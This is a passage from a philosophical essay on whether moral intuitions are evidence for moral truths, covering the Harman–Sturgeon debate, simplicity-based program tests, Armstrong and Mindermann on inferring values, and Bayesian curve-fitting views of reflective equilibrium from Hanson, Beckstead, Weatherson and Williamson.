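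### If the act had not been wrong

Nicholas Sturgeon, a defender of moral facts, accepted in 1984 that explanation matters but argued that moral facts do explain some things. His test was that if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false. Applying the test here means asking whether the witness would still have thought the children were doing something wrong if they had not been.

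If the children hadn't been doing anything wrong, she probably wouldn't have condemned them. The wrongness of an act depends on its ordinary features, such as the pain it causes, so they would have had to be doing something else, such as feeding the cat. Sturgeon gave a similar argument about Hitler, whose depravity seems to be part of why he did what he did, since he wouldn't have started a world war if he hadn't been depraved.

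An opponent will say that this changes the wrong thing, and that we should keep the burning cat but suppose that burning it was not wrong. The witness would still have condemned it, because her upbringing would have been the same. Sturgeon answers that for this version of the test we have to assume that her background moral beliefs are wildly and systematically mistaken (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2009). If we make the same assumption about the physicist's beliefs, so that vapour trails do not indicate protons, he too would still have thought, "There goes a proton," and his observation would fail the test as badly as hers.

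Harman replied in 1986 that Sturgeon's counterfactuals prove too little. Someone who held that wrongness always accompanies certain natural features but never has any effect would accept all of these counterfactuals. Harman wanted an account of *how* an act's wrongness helps produce someone's disapproval, and he didn't think Sturgeon had given one.

Pust also rejected Sturgeon's reply, and one of his reasons applies to the clerk's table. When a philosopher judges Transplant, the description fixes everything about the case. We can't ask what the philosopher would have thought if the surgeon had been doing something else, since that would be a different case. We also can't easily ask what she would have thought if the same act had been permissible, because if it is wrong, an act exactly like it could not have been permissible. On the standard theory of such conditionals, an "if" clause that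 could not have been true makes the conditional trivially true, so the test would count every necessary truth as relevant to everything.

Sturgeon's comparison with the physicist still seems right about a single observation, since anyone with sufficiently mistaken background beliefs will misread it. The physicist's advantage comes from all his other observations, because if there were no protons, he would also have trouble explaining the results of other detectors, the weight of hydrogen and much of chemistry.

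### What an external world saves

Solomonoff's method compares explanations of a whole record, which makes it possible to say more exactly what the physicist's other observations contribute. Suppose a camera takes 1,000 photographs of a room from different places, and that each photograph takes a million bits to describe by itself. A program that listed them separately would need a billion bits. Another program might contain a three-dimensional model of the room, at 20 million bits, and then a further 11,000 bits per photograph for the camera's position and the graininess of the picture. That comes to 31 million bits, a saving of about 97%. (I have invented the numbers, but the size of the saving is not unusual for pictures of one place.)

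No single photograph requires the room, but including it shortens the program because one room accounts for many pictures. A predictor that uses the room can also forecast how it will look from a new angle. An advocate of moral facts can propose a similar test. They would start with the shortest program for the whole record that includes physics, psychology and history but gives no act a moral status. They would then add a component that does, and let the rest of the program use it. If the shortest program with this component is shorter than the one without it, the record supports moral facts in much the same way as the photographs support the room. Philosophers could run the same test on facts about knowledge, causation or personal identity.

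Harman came close to this test when he discussed colour. He thought that scientists might one day explain all our colour perceptions by surfaces, light and the nervous system. We would still say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, since referring to colours makes the explanation much simpler. He denied that moral facts simplify explanations in this way, because it always seems more accurate to explain a person's moral reactions by her moral views. He argued that mathematics also has better support than ethics, since physicists use it to explain their observations. For example, a program for predicting vapour trails would be much longer without addition.

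The test is easy to pass in an uninteresting way. Suppose the clerk questions 1,000 people who all follow the three-clause rule, which takes 120 bits to store, and who each have some personal quirks. Storing the rule once instead of 1,000 times saves nearly 120,000 bits. But a psychologist would also store it once, and would call it a description of what these people learned as children. A shared component shows that the verdicts have something in common, which could be the people's upbringing.

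A harder version of the test is to give the program a full list of the acts people *count* as wrong, and then see whether adding a list of the acts that *are* wrong makes it shorter. The second list can't help if it is identical to the first, and otherwise it has to save more length than it adds by predicting something that people's moral views do not, such as how societies change. A possible example is Sturgeon's suggestion that organised opposition to slavery grew strong in Britain, France and North America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries partly because slavery in the Americas was much worse than earlier kinds.

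Such a component need not be long. If it took 200 bits, it would only have to save 200 bits somewhere in a library of billions. But other components of about the same length could save the same bits. "Worse" in Sturgeon's example might help with prediction because it stands for more deaths, more whippings and more families broken up, and a historian could mention those without ranking them morally. Apparently nobody has run even a rough version of the test, and an exact version is impossible because no computer can find the shortest program.

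What failing the test would mean depends on what one takes moral facts to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, and on one common view natural facts are those that can help explain our experiences. A naturalist who thinks that wrongness is the causing of needless suffering can point out that the program already includes suffering, because suffering explains screams, scars and visits to the doctor. But adding a line that defines wrongness this way would make the program longer without changing its predictions. Other realists think that moral facts cause nothing, so they expect moral facts to fail the test and don't see this as a problem.

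Some philosophical facts may have better prospects. Timothy Williamson has argued that knowledge explains behaviour better than true belief does. In his example, a burglar ransacks a house all night, although each extra hour raises the risk of getting caught. One explanation is that he knew there was a diamond in the house. If someone had instead told him falsely that the diamond was under the bed, his belief that it was in the house would have been true, but it would not have been knowledge. He would probably have looked under the bed and gone home. A program that predicts what burglars do might well be shorter if it keeps track of what they know.

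### A Darwinian explanation of the verdicts

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes the psychological explanation of moral verdicts look even shorter. She argued that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Creatures who cared for their children and returned favours tended to leave more descendants, so it isn't surprising that we approve of both. Street asked realists, who believe that moral truths do not depend on our attitudes, how this influence relates to those truths.

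If the selection pressures on our moral attitudes had no relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had pushed us towards it. If there is a relation, presumably our ancestors did better because they could detect moral truths. But a simpler and better scientific explanation is that certain attitudes led to more surviving children. The detection hypothesis adds moral truths and a means of perceiving them to the predictor, yet predicts the same verdicts.

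The realist David Enoch replied that we could explain why our verdicts match the truth without supposing that anyone detected it. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours attitudes that promote survival, so it will favour attitudes that roughly match what is good. Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral claim in order to defend our moral claims. He can answer that we also have to rely on our senses when we explain why our senses are reliable. His reply seems to show that verdicts could be accurate even if moral facts didn't cause them. But it gives the predictor no reason to add moral facts, because the claim that survival is good doesn't help predict what anybody will say.

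### What the verdicts are evidence for

One response is to accept that verdicts are evidence about the person who gives them and argue that this is what a philosopher needs. In *Philosophical Theory and Intuitional Evidence*, Goldman and Pust (1998) started from the condition that a kind of mental state can be a basic source of evidence only if its instances reliably indicate that what they represent is true. Eyesight meets this condition in good light. For intuitions to meet it, they proposed, we should take them to be about the thinker's own concepts, understood as psychological structures. When a reader of Gettier denies that Smith knows that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket, her reaction is good evidence about her concept of knowledge, because that concept helped to produce it.

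They called this approach mentalism. On the rival view, extra-mentalism, philosophy is about things outside the head, such as knowledge or justice itself, and *Intuition and its critics* notes that philosophers often use intuitions this way. *Philosophical Intuitions and the Need for an Explanation* applies Harman's standard to philosophers' intuitions and finds that they give us some initial justification for beliefs about our concepts, so mentalism can satisfy even that standard.

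The proposal to predict intuitions works well for the mentalist. The program that best predicts the respondent's verdicts about knowledge would contain a description of her concept of knowledge, perhaps with some allowance for slips. But the result is only about her. If a second respondent thinks that Smith does know, the mentalist can conclude that the two have different concepts, and neither verdict is evidence against the other. This may be tolerable for "know", which people use slightly differently, but most people who argue about whether a surgeon may take a patient's organs do not think they are just using words differently.

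By 2001, Pust himself no longer found that defence entirely satisfactory. He now attacked the principle behind the sceptical arguments, which is roughly that a person may believe a claim only if it helps to explain why she makes the judgments she does. Reports of the judgments themselves are exempt. The principle isn't obvious, and many beliefs that seem justified break it. Philosophers who defend it have usually appealed to intuitions about when a belief is justified, which are the kind of evidence it excludes. The principle is also itself a claim about justification, and such claims seem to explain people's judgments no better than moral claims do, so anyone who follows the principle consistently has to stop believing it.

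Similarly, advice such as "believe what the shortest program implies" doesn't appear to be part of the shortest program for any record of verdicts, unless someone in the record believes it. A philosopher who uses Solomonoff's method therefore relies on at least one claim that she didn't get from it. Pust's argument suggests that a claim can be credible without helping to explain why anyone accepts it. The argument doesn't show that the program contains moral facts, and Pust admitted that it is not a complete defence of intuitions.

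### Recording the fact instead of the reaction

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson argues that the mistake comes earlier, when philosophers decide what their evidence is. He complains that they "psychologise" it. Asked for evidence against defining knowledge as justified true belief, a philosopher ought to answer that Smith has a justified true belief but doesn't know. When a sceptic challenges her, she makes the safer claim that it *seems* to her that Smith doesn't know. But that is a fact about herself, and she can't get from it to facts about knowledge. Scientists don't normally do this. An astronomer who sees a comet reports the comet, although a sceptic could press her to report only how the sky seems to her.

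Accepting the complaint would change what the clerk writes down. At present, a row of the table means "when asked about Transplant, the respondent answered 0." On Williamson's approach, it would mean "in Transplant, taking the organs is impermissible." A theory of the respondent's upbringing would then not help predict the rows, because they would no longer be about her. Only a program that works out which acts are permissible could do well, so the winning program would be about ethics.

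This removes the original objection, but gives the clerk a much harder job. If two respondents disagree about Transplant, a record of reactions can include both answers, but at most one of them can be a fact about the case. The clerk has to decide which, if either, to enter, and the predictor can't help her because it treats whatever she enters as correct. Williamson accepts that evidence is fallible in this way, since he holds that our evidence is what we know and that we can be wrong about whether we know something. A false verdict that looked like knowledge will go into the record, and programs will then gain weight by fitting it. Williamson has discussed this danger himself, calling it overfitting.

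Michael Huemer's view offers a way to keep the record of reactions and still reach conclusions about ethics. He holds that if something seems true to a person, that gives her some justification for believing it, as long as she has no particular reason to doubt it. He calls this phenomenal conservatism and applies it to perception, memory and moral intuition. Someone who looks at a table has reason to believe that there is a table, without first having to show that tables are the best explanation of her experience. Likewise, the respondent would have some reason to believe that the surgeon may not take the organs, simply because it seems so to her.

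Critics worry about how things come to seem true. In an example of Peter Markie's, a yellow nugget looks like gold to two prospectors, to one because he has learned to recognise gold and to the other because he badly wants it to be gold. Most people would say that only the expert has good reason to believe it is gold. Huemer can answer that the second man has a reason for doubt once he finds out about his wishful thinking. The clerk could help here, because a program that predicts the respondent's reactions may show where they come from. She has a reason to distrust her verdicts if they depend on whether the victim shares her accent, but it isn't obvious that she does if they depend on consent. She can't learn from the program which of these discoveries should bother her.

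### A program without labels

Describing the person judging would come closer to describing what she judges if moral truth depended on what people value. Hardly anyone accepts the crudest view of this kind, because it implies that the respondent could never be mistaken. On that view, taking the visitor's organs is wrong for her because she condemns it, so a forecast of her verdict would also be a forecast of the moral fact. Street, who rejects realism, thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own values, and people can easily be wrong about what follows. Ideal-observer theories appeal instead to what a suitably informed and impartial judge would approve of. On either approach, the philosopher still has to separate the respondent's values from her mistakes.

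In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that simplicity is not enough for a machine to work out what a person wants from what she does. They described the person by two components: a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her irrationality. An observer sees only the behaviour. They generously assumed that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her would reveal nothing more.

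Even then, any values at all fit her behaviour if one chooses the right planner to go with them. Applied to the respondent, their simplest examples come out as follows:

- She values nothing, and merely has a disposition to give the answers she gives.
- She values giving exactly those answers, and never makes a mistake.
- She values giving the opposite answer in every case, and always gets it wrong.

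These are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for short programs doesn't rule them out. Suppose there is a sensible account of her, with her real values and biases. Running that account yields her answers, and a few more lines of code turn the answers into any of the three absurd accounts. So each absurd account is at most slightly longer than the sensible one. Reversing both the values and the biases in the sensible account produces another account that gives the same answers and is almost exactly as long.

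They went on to argue that the sensible account is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that separates values from errors has to specify how much of each price was an error, which isn't necessary for predicting the price. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The results also assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, and a language could be designed to make the sensible account the shortest.

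The clerk's table shows how the problem could arise in a more ordinary case than a woman who always means the opposite. Suppose the clerk adds columns for whether any victim is a child and whether the previous case was gruesome, and two programs each reproduce all 100 verdicts. One contains the three-clause rule and a list of biases. The other contains only learned dispositions, each with a numerical strength. It starts from −1, adds the strengths for whichever features are present, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero.

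| Feature of the case | Moral rule plus biases | Learned dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| The rescue saves more than it harms | Rule: required, unless the victims consent | +2 |
| The harm is the means of the rescue | Rule: forbidden, unless the victims consent | −2 |
| The victims consent | Rule: permitted | +4 |
| A victim is a child | Bias: always answers 0 | −10 |
| The previous case was gruesome | Bias: always answers 0 | −10 |

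In Transplant, for example, the dispositions give −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, so the answer is 0, and the rule also gives 0. The two programs agree on every row anyone could add to the table, so no further verdict will favour one over the other. Their starting weights may differ, because one is probably a few bits shorter, but that difference comes from how compactly a programmer can write the same pattern in two ways. It is hard to see why it should be evidence of whether the respondent has a moral rule.

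The words "rule" and "bias" in the middle column don't affect the program either, just as a computer ignores the comments that programmers leave for one another. Moving the line about children from the list of biases to the rule would turn a weakness in the respondent's thinking into a fourth principle of her ethics, but the program would be exactly as long and give the same answers. Many people would want to make that change for children and very few would for gruesome stories, but they aren't getting this preference from the 100 verdicts.

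None of this matters for predicting verdicts, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants principles to live by, because she has to know which lines of the program to keep.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that asking the respondent which verdicts she stands by can settle the matter without further assumptions. People's views about their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. If the respondent is shown that a gruesome story made her stricter about the next case, she will probably disown verdicts like that one, and she will probably stand by the ones about children. But her answers are also behaviour, and the clerk would need a reason to treat them as her considered view instead of as another product of her upbringing.

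Armstrong and Mindermann did not think the problem was hopeless. People constantly judge one another irrational, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and hoped that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment include several. He decided in advance that fear, self-interest and ignorance of the facts cause judges to make mistakes, and he could not have worked that out from a list of their verdicts.

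## Weighing simplicity against fit when intuitions are unreliable

Rawls left out unreliable verdicts, whereas scientists more often keep unreliable measurements and allow for error. A physicist might hang fifty different weights from a spring and measure each stretch. She would then draw a straight line close to most of the points, rather than a curve through all fifty, and attribute the gaps to the limits of her ruler and eyesight. Some philosophers think ethics should work the same way, with intuitions as the points and moral theories as the curves.

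### Two theories and one hundred verdicts

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, a paper on medical ethics, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) compares weighing intuitions to fitting a curve to data. A curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points, and a straight line can fit any points if one allows for large enough errors. A Bayesian therefore assigns a prior to each combination of a curve and an account of the errors, then updates on the data. The larger the errors she expects, the more she should prefer the simpler of two curves, because large errors produce bumps in the data that look like bends in the curve.

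Hanson thought this explains how people with the same intuitions can reach different reflective equilibria. Someone who expects few errors and has no particular preference for simplicity will accept nearly every intuition. Someone who expects large errors will mostly keep the principles she initially found plausible.

Suppose the clerk has two theories of the respondent's 100 verdicts. Theory S takes 50 bits to state and misses 20 verdicts, while theory C takes 120 bits and misses 3. Under either theory, each verdict independently has a chance *e* of being an error. The clerk scores a theory by adding its length to the log loss used earlier, which is log₂(1/*e*) bits for each miss and log₂(1/(1−*e*)) bits for each hit. The theory with the lower total has more weight in the mixture.

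| Assumed error rate | Cost of a miss | Cost of a hit | Total for S | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits | 184 | 141 |
| 5% | 4.32 bits | 0.07 bits | 142 | 140 |
| 30% | 1.74 bits | 0.51 bits | 126 | 175 |

Theory C needs 70 more bits than theory S but matches 17 more of the respondent's verdicts. If her error rate is 1%, each of those verdicts is worth 6.6 bits, and C wins by about 43 bits, or odds of several trillion to one. At 5% the theories nearly tie, and they break even at about 5.4%. At 30% each verdict is worth only 1.2 bits, and S wins by about 49 bits.

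### Where the error rate comes from

The 100 verdicts are the same in every row, so the assumed error rate determines which theory wins. The clerk could score each theory at the rate that gives it the lowest total, which is 20% for S and 3% for C. Ignoring the few bits needed to state the rates, S then wins with 122 bits to C's 139. But this method excuses a theory's failures, since S's 20% rate comes from treating every verdict S misses as mistaken.

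The result changes again with more verdicts. If each theory keeps missing verdicts at its current rate, C catches up after about 133 verdicts and leads by 35 bits after 200. Even if the clerk keeps assuming an error rate of 30%, C catches up after about 340. Random error therefore favours simple theories only while verdicts are scarce, and philosophers can always invent more cases.

The clerk might instead measure the error rate by asking about each case twice, some months apart. If 5% of the respondent's answers are random slips, her two answers will differ in about 9.5% of cases. But if she gives the same wrong answer both times, the clerk will count it as reliable.

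Finding stable errors requires some independent idea of the right answer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that some deeply held moral beliefs come from heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that sometimes lead to mistakes. But ethics has no independent standard that would show which of these beliefs are mistaken, just as it has none for the value of saving two children.

Hanson tried to avoid this problem by asking where intuitions come from. Many people feel strongly that it is wrong to deny the poor health care, and economists who recommend competition for most goods hesitate to recommend it for medicine. He suggested that our ancestors nursed sick allies largely to show their loyalty. Nursing showed loyalty well because it was a rare and large sacrifice, whereas insurance has since made medical care a small and regular expense. If this is right, intuitions about health care arose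 from accidents of ancient life, and they benefit the carer and her group while seeming to be for the patient's sake. Philosophers commonly treat both features as signs of error, a practice Hanson did not defend further.

Hanson's account of our ancestors is speculative, and he noted that no such overall account was widely accepted. It also isn't clear how much such an account could show. Parents presumably want to save their own children because this helped their ancestors' genes to spread, but few people think parents should therefore doubt that they ought to save them. Hanson concluded that the more error we expect, the more we should favour simple principles that depend little on context, and that this might lead us as far as utilitarianism, though it need not.

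He was bolder in a later blog post, *Minimal Morality*, where he asked what to believe if moral intuitions are extremely unreliable. He looked for the simplest pattern in millions of everyday cases, such as picking up a dropped pencil or scratching an itch, and concluded that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else minds. This is close to preference utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences. One reader asked whether anybody has a *moral* intuition about picking up a pencil. Another objected that talk of an error rate requires an objective standard of accuracy.

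Another difficulty is that, at an error rate of 50%, the scoring rule adds exactly 1 bit to a theory's score for either a hit or a miss, so the verdicts don't affect the ranking and the shortest theory wins. "Everything is permissible" would then rank above any form of utilitarianism because it is shorter. Hanson could reply that he meant very large errors, not complete unreliability, but then he needs at least a rough estimate of how large they are.

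### Beckstead's argument

Nick Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), bases a method on the comparison between ethics and curve fitting. It defends the claim that what matters most is how our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. Few people have accepted this, so Beckstead had to explain how so many could be wrong. He insists that curve fitting is more than an analogy for ethics because intuitions literally are data, and that we should update on them as we would on any other data.

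On his account, a prior in ethics includes background beliefs about what morality is, hunches about which theories are likely to be true, and general standards such as a preference for simplicity. The less we trust our intuitions, the more these should count.

Some philosophers would object that ethics is a priori, meaning that we can settle its questions by thought alone, and so needs different standards from science. Beckstead replied with an example from mathematics. Imagine people who cannot prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but who have a fallible way of testing particular functions. Their confidence in the generalisation should depend on how plausible it was initially, how many functions have passed, and how often the test gives the wrong answer. If it is wrong 20% of the time at random, they can repeat it 100 times on one function and trust the majority result,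 but repetition does not help if the test is always wrong about certain kinds of function.

He mainly criticised the habit of rejecting a theory because of one striking counterexample. Suppose a theory conflicts with an intuition from a source that is right 60% of the time. The theory can still be more than 40% likely, because the intuition isn't our only evidence. If the rest of the evidence favours the theory over its rival by 10 to 1, the intuition, which favours the rival by 60 to 40, reduces those odds to about 6.7 to 1. After five independent intuitions of this kind, the theory would still be slightly ahead.

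Beckstead made an exception for counterexamples that reveal something the theory's supporters had overlooked. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, and it appeals to those who think that quality of life matters more than the number of people. Derek Parfit imagined a hell full of people in agony and a second hell with the same people plus many others who suffer slightly less. Average well-being is higher in the second hell, so average utilitarianism implies that it is better. Beckstead considers this very strong evidence against the theory because its supporters had mostly been thinking about happy lives and because nearly everyone is confident that adding miserable people makes things worse.

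Beckstead cites history and psychology to show that moral error is common. Confident people, including great philosophers, have held appalling views about slaves, women, foreigners and many other groups. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. In one psychology experiment, participants chose between two ways of saving 4,500 refugees from cholera, and they preferred to save them in a camp of 11,000 rather than in one of 250,000. Moral biases are harder to detect than errors in arithmetic, so Beckstead expects that many remain undiscovered. He compares them to small pellets that a child has spilled on a carpet along with large ones. If we find more of the large pellets, that is no reason to think the child spilled fewer small ones.

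His last kind of evidence consists of proofs that some confident judgments contradict one another. In Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, population A has 10 billion people with excellent lives. A+ has the same people, just as well off, plus a separate group of 10 billion whose lives are less good but still very good. In B, everyone is equally well off, at a level between those of the two groups in A+ but high enough that total well-being is greater than in A+. Many people judge that A+ is no worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. They also accept that "better than" is transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+. This contradicts the first judgment.

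This is perhaps his best evidence, because it shows, without assuming any moral theory, that at least one of four confident judgments is false, though not which one.

The argument's implications depend on the prior, and Beckstead did not claim that the prior must favour simplicity. He noted that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity is a virtue in ethics at all. If the evidence from history, psychology and the paradoxes shows that people judge cases badly, it is also a reason to distrust their hunches about which theories are plausible.

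### When the errors agree

Noise is error that varies independently from one verdict to the next, and bias is error in the same direction across many verdicts. Beckstead illustrates the difference with two compasses. The first can be wrong by up to 90 degrees, but it errs left as often as right, so anyone who watches it long enough can work out where north is. Someone makes the second by taking a single reading from the first and setting the needle to hover around that direction. Watching it longer shows only where the needle tends to point, which may not be north.

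The scoring rule treats every error as independent noise. Suppose that touching a victim makes no moral difference, but disgust leads the respondent to condemn any rescue that involves it. The clerk tests ten such cases. At an error rate of 5%, each condemnation favours a theory with a rule against touching by 19 to 1, so all ten favour it by about 6 trillion to 1. But if all ten come from one feeling, and there was a 5% chance that the respondent had it, then together they favour the rule by only about 19 to 1. Further cases would add almost nothing, yet a clerk who treats the verdicts as independent becomes more certain of the false theory with each one.

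For this reason, Beckstead thinks that a theory suffers little from many variations on one counterexample and much more from counterexamples of different kinds.

Bias also weakens the advice to prefer simpler theories. A preference for short programs keeps random errors out of a theory because they have no pattern, so a program needs extra bits to encode each one. But a bias has a pattern, which may be as short as "men outrank women" or "ignore how many people are affected," and a preference for simplicity doesn't protect against biases that short. These may be the errors that matter most, since nearly all of Beckstead's evidence concerns errors that many people share.

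### Trusting abstract intuitions more

Michael Huemer, whose phenomenal conservatism gives every intuition some initial credibility, has proposed sorting intuitions by their exposure to bias. Intuitions about particular cases are vulnerable to emotion and self-interest. Intuitions about moderately general matters, such as sexual conduct or duties to one's country, often reflect culture or evolution. Huemer trusts formal intuitions more, which set limits on moral judgments without approving or condemning anything in particular. Two examples are that "better than" is transitive and that acts alike in every non-moral respect are alike morally. Emotion or tribal loyalty seems unlikely to make someone believe these if they were false.

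Michael Huemer calls his position revisionary intuitionism because he expects the trustworthy intuitions to overturn much of common-sense morality. He has defended what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives.

Formal intuitions may have weaknesses too. As Huemer recognises, people easily accept a general principle because it fits the few examples that come to mind. Beckstead does not share Huemer's preference for abstract intuitions, since he thinks we overestimate the reliability of judgments about both cases and principles. Temkin has used long series of cases to argue against transitivity. In one kind of series, each outcome replaces a pain with a slightly milder one that lasts much longer, and so seems worse than the outcome before it. The series starts with years of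 torture and ends with a mild ache over an enormously long life, yet the last outcome doesn't seem worse than the first. Huemer would keep transitivity and give up one of the judgments about the series. But Temkin's argument relies on several judgments that seem very secure, so even someone who trusts formal intuitions more than other intuitions has to decide how much more weight to give them.

### Gettier's cases as noise

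Epistemologists usually give up a theory of knowledge once it conflicts with a clear intuition, whereas utilitarians have kept their theory despite such conflicts for two centuries. In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) argued that the epistemologists are usually mistaken, using the definition of knowledge as justified true belief as his example. In his view, a good theory should violate few intuitions, especially strong ones, but it should also avoid unacceptable theoretical consequences, use concepts that matter elsewhere, and be simple. A theory can therefore be "reformist" but not "revolutionary". For example, the theory that a person knows something whenever the person exists and it is true would be very simple, but it would get almost every case wrong.

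The old definition of knowledge as justified true belief does badly on Gettier's cases but perhaps better than its rivals on everything else. Weatherson thought it possible, though perhaps not likely, that the definition is correct. He based this on the view that a word refers to the property that best combines fit with how people use the word and naturalness, which is roughly how well the property marks a real division in the world. People once misapplied their own words when they called whales fish and denied that the sun was a star. Perhaps we make the same mistake when we deny that Smith knows who will get the job.

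This gives simplicity a role in finding the truth without assuming that the world is simple. But it requires us to compare how natural different properties are. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-Fitting*, repeats an objection he made with Stephen Crowley, that nobody can tell whether justified true belief is more or less natural than true belief from a reliable process. Knowledge may be more natural than either. John Turri, in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, criticised Weatherson's defence of the old definition and offered a new defence, but concluded that the definition is false.

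Weinberg prefers to argue from the noise in people's verdicts. He accepts that people judge knowledge fairly reliably, but experimenters have found that philosophical verdicts shift with things like the order of the cases and even the font. In his view, epistemologists should therefore demand more evidence before they add a clause to a theory, especially where verdicts are noisiest, as with the man who sees the one real barn among many fakes and believes it is a barn. He concludes only that the old definition of knowledge may still be correct.

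His argument is weakest for Gettier's original kind of case. He and two colleagues had found signs that verdicts on such cases differ between cultures, but later studies did not confirm this and found that people tend to deny knowledge in these cases. If a clause to handle them takes 30 bits and verdicts have an error rate of 1%, five verdicts are enough to justify adding it. Defending the old definition where most people agree requires claiming that they share a bias, and random error in their verdicts is not evidence of a shared bias.

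### Overfitting

In statistics, a model overfits when it follows accidents in the data as well as the real pattern, which usually makes it worse at predicting new data. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers often overfit, and that many of their data come from heuristics that are useful but unreliable in unusual cases. For example, we tend to assume that a tiny change makes no difference to how we should classify something. This works well in daily life, but if taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, we can take away every grain and still have a heap. A philosopher who treats each step as a datum may invent a complicated logic in order to accept every step.

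Williamson's main example is the recent fashion for hyperintensional theories, which distinguish between claims that are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. Kit Fine's best-known case for such distinctions concerns Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Neither could exist without the other, yet the set seems to exist because Socrates does, not the other way round. Williamson suspects that heuristics produce such judgments and that the new theories are fitted to errors. Their defenders can answer that the same distinction is useful in many other areas, such as explaining why an act is wrong. An extra parameter that keeps working in new cases is not overfitting, so the dispute depends on how well these theories handle cases they weren't designed for.

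Williamson does not put Gettier's cases in this category. He has shown that simple formal models of knowledge, of the kind logicians already used for other purposes, contain justified true beliefs that are not knowledge. This supports Gettier's verdict without relying on anyone's reaction to his cases.

Audrey Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, extends the concern to ethics. She distinguishes moral laws, which have no exceptions, from moral models, which may be simplified or even false but help us predict which acts are wrong. Philosophers tend to revise a model whenever it implies something unwelcome about a new case. This encourages ad hoc additions. A model with enough of them can fit anything, including bad data, so its fit is no evidence that its parts have any real connection, and it is likely to go wrong in new cases.

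Her historical example is Kant, who held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end, but also accepted the superiority of husbands over wives. The first principle does not mention sex. Adding a clause about husbands makes the model fit the opinions of Kant's neighbours, but also makes it more complicated and, as we now think, wrong.

The clause is certainly bad, but statisticians probably wouldn't call it overfitting. Their standard test is to hide some of the data, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden part. If Kant had fitted his model to half his neighbours' verdicts, the clause about husbands would probably have helped him predict the other half, including their views on women's property and women in public life. Powers says that an overfitted model predicts badly. This one does predict the moral facts badly, but Kant could test it only against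 the verdicts, and the clause fits a bias found throughout them.

Powers doubts that hiding data would work in ethics, and she would use simplicity only to break ties between models that are otherwise equally good. She proposes that we revise a model mainly in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "harm one to save many" generates the ordinary trolley cases. It is less clear that it generates Frances Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a tractor is also heading for the five people, and the one person hit by the diverted trolley will stop the tractor. A model of when we may harm one person to save many could reasonably ignore that case.

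This would exclude some odd cases, though Powers admits that they may be important for other reasons. It would not settle the main disagreements, because Transplant and the original trolley case, the pair that makes the subject difficult, both come from the simple rule.

### Whether moral truth is simple

The approach is more persuasive if the truth in ethics is simple. Physicists have some reason to expect simplicity, because simple laws have often predicted new observations. Ethics has no comparable record. Its best substitute may be the history of moral reform, in which reformers often removed exceptions. A principle that protects everyone is shorter than one that protects everyone except slaves, women and foreigners. But reformers also added distinctions, for example between adults and children who commit crimes, or between enemy soldiers who are fighting and those who have surrendered,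 so it would be hard to show that our moral code has become shorter overall.

Pluralists believe there are several basic values or duties and no single principle that underlies them. W. D. Ross listed duties to keep promises, make amends, return kindnesses, distribute goods justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Breaking a promise to produce slightly more happiness seems wrong to most people, and Ross thought it a mistake to explain this judgment away for the sake of a tidier system. Nagel similarly argued that there are different kinds of value with no common scale: obligations, rights, utility, the value of achievements such as art and science, and commitment to one's own projects.

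Pluralism is especially plausible if morality depends on what people care about. Evolution gave us separate attachments to children, friends, fairness and reputation, and we have no obvious reason to expect one short formula to cover them all. A moral realist can't use this argument, but she has no obvious reason to expect a short formula either. The theorems about universal induction don't give her such a reason, and which formula counts as short depends partly on the programming language.

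Pluralism also need not add much complexity. If each of Ross's seven duties had a fixed weight that took 10 bits to state, the weights would take 70 bits, exactly the difference between C and S. At the miss rates in the example, better fit would offset them after 133 verdicts.

Ross, however, would not have accepted fixed weights, because he thought we have to judge each case individually when duties conflict. If a short rule does describe those judgments, a predictor could find it even if Ross didn't know he was following one. If no such rule exists, the theory has to grow with every new case and will never be shorter than a list of the verdicts, however many there are.

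People can use a simple theory without believing that ethics is simple, and Powers's distinction between models and laws allows for this. Ten inaccurate measurements of a gently curving line may be too few to reveal the curve, and a straight line will then often predict the eleventh better than a more flexible curve would. Similarly, someone who has little time and distrusts her own judgment might do well to follow "never harm one person as a means of saving others", even if she suspects it has exceptions she can't reliably identify.

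## Judgments that are shaped and revised by the theories they test

Critics of utilitarianism have imagined a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart admitted that his theory could require the sheriff to frame the man, and that most people would find this appalling. He kept the theory and was inclined to conclude that common moral opinion was wrong.

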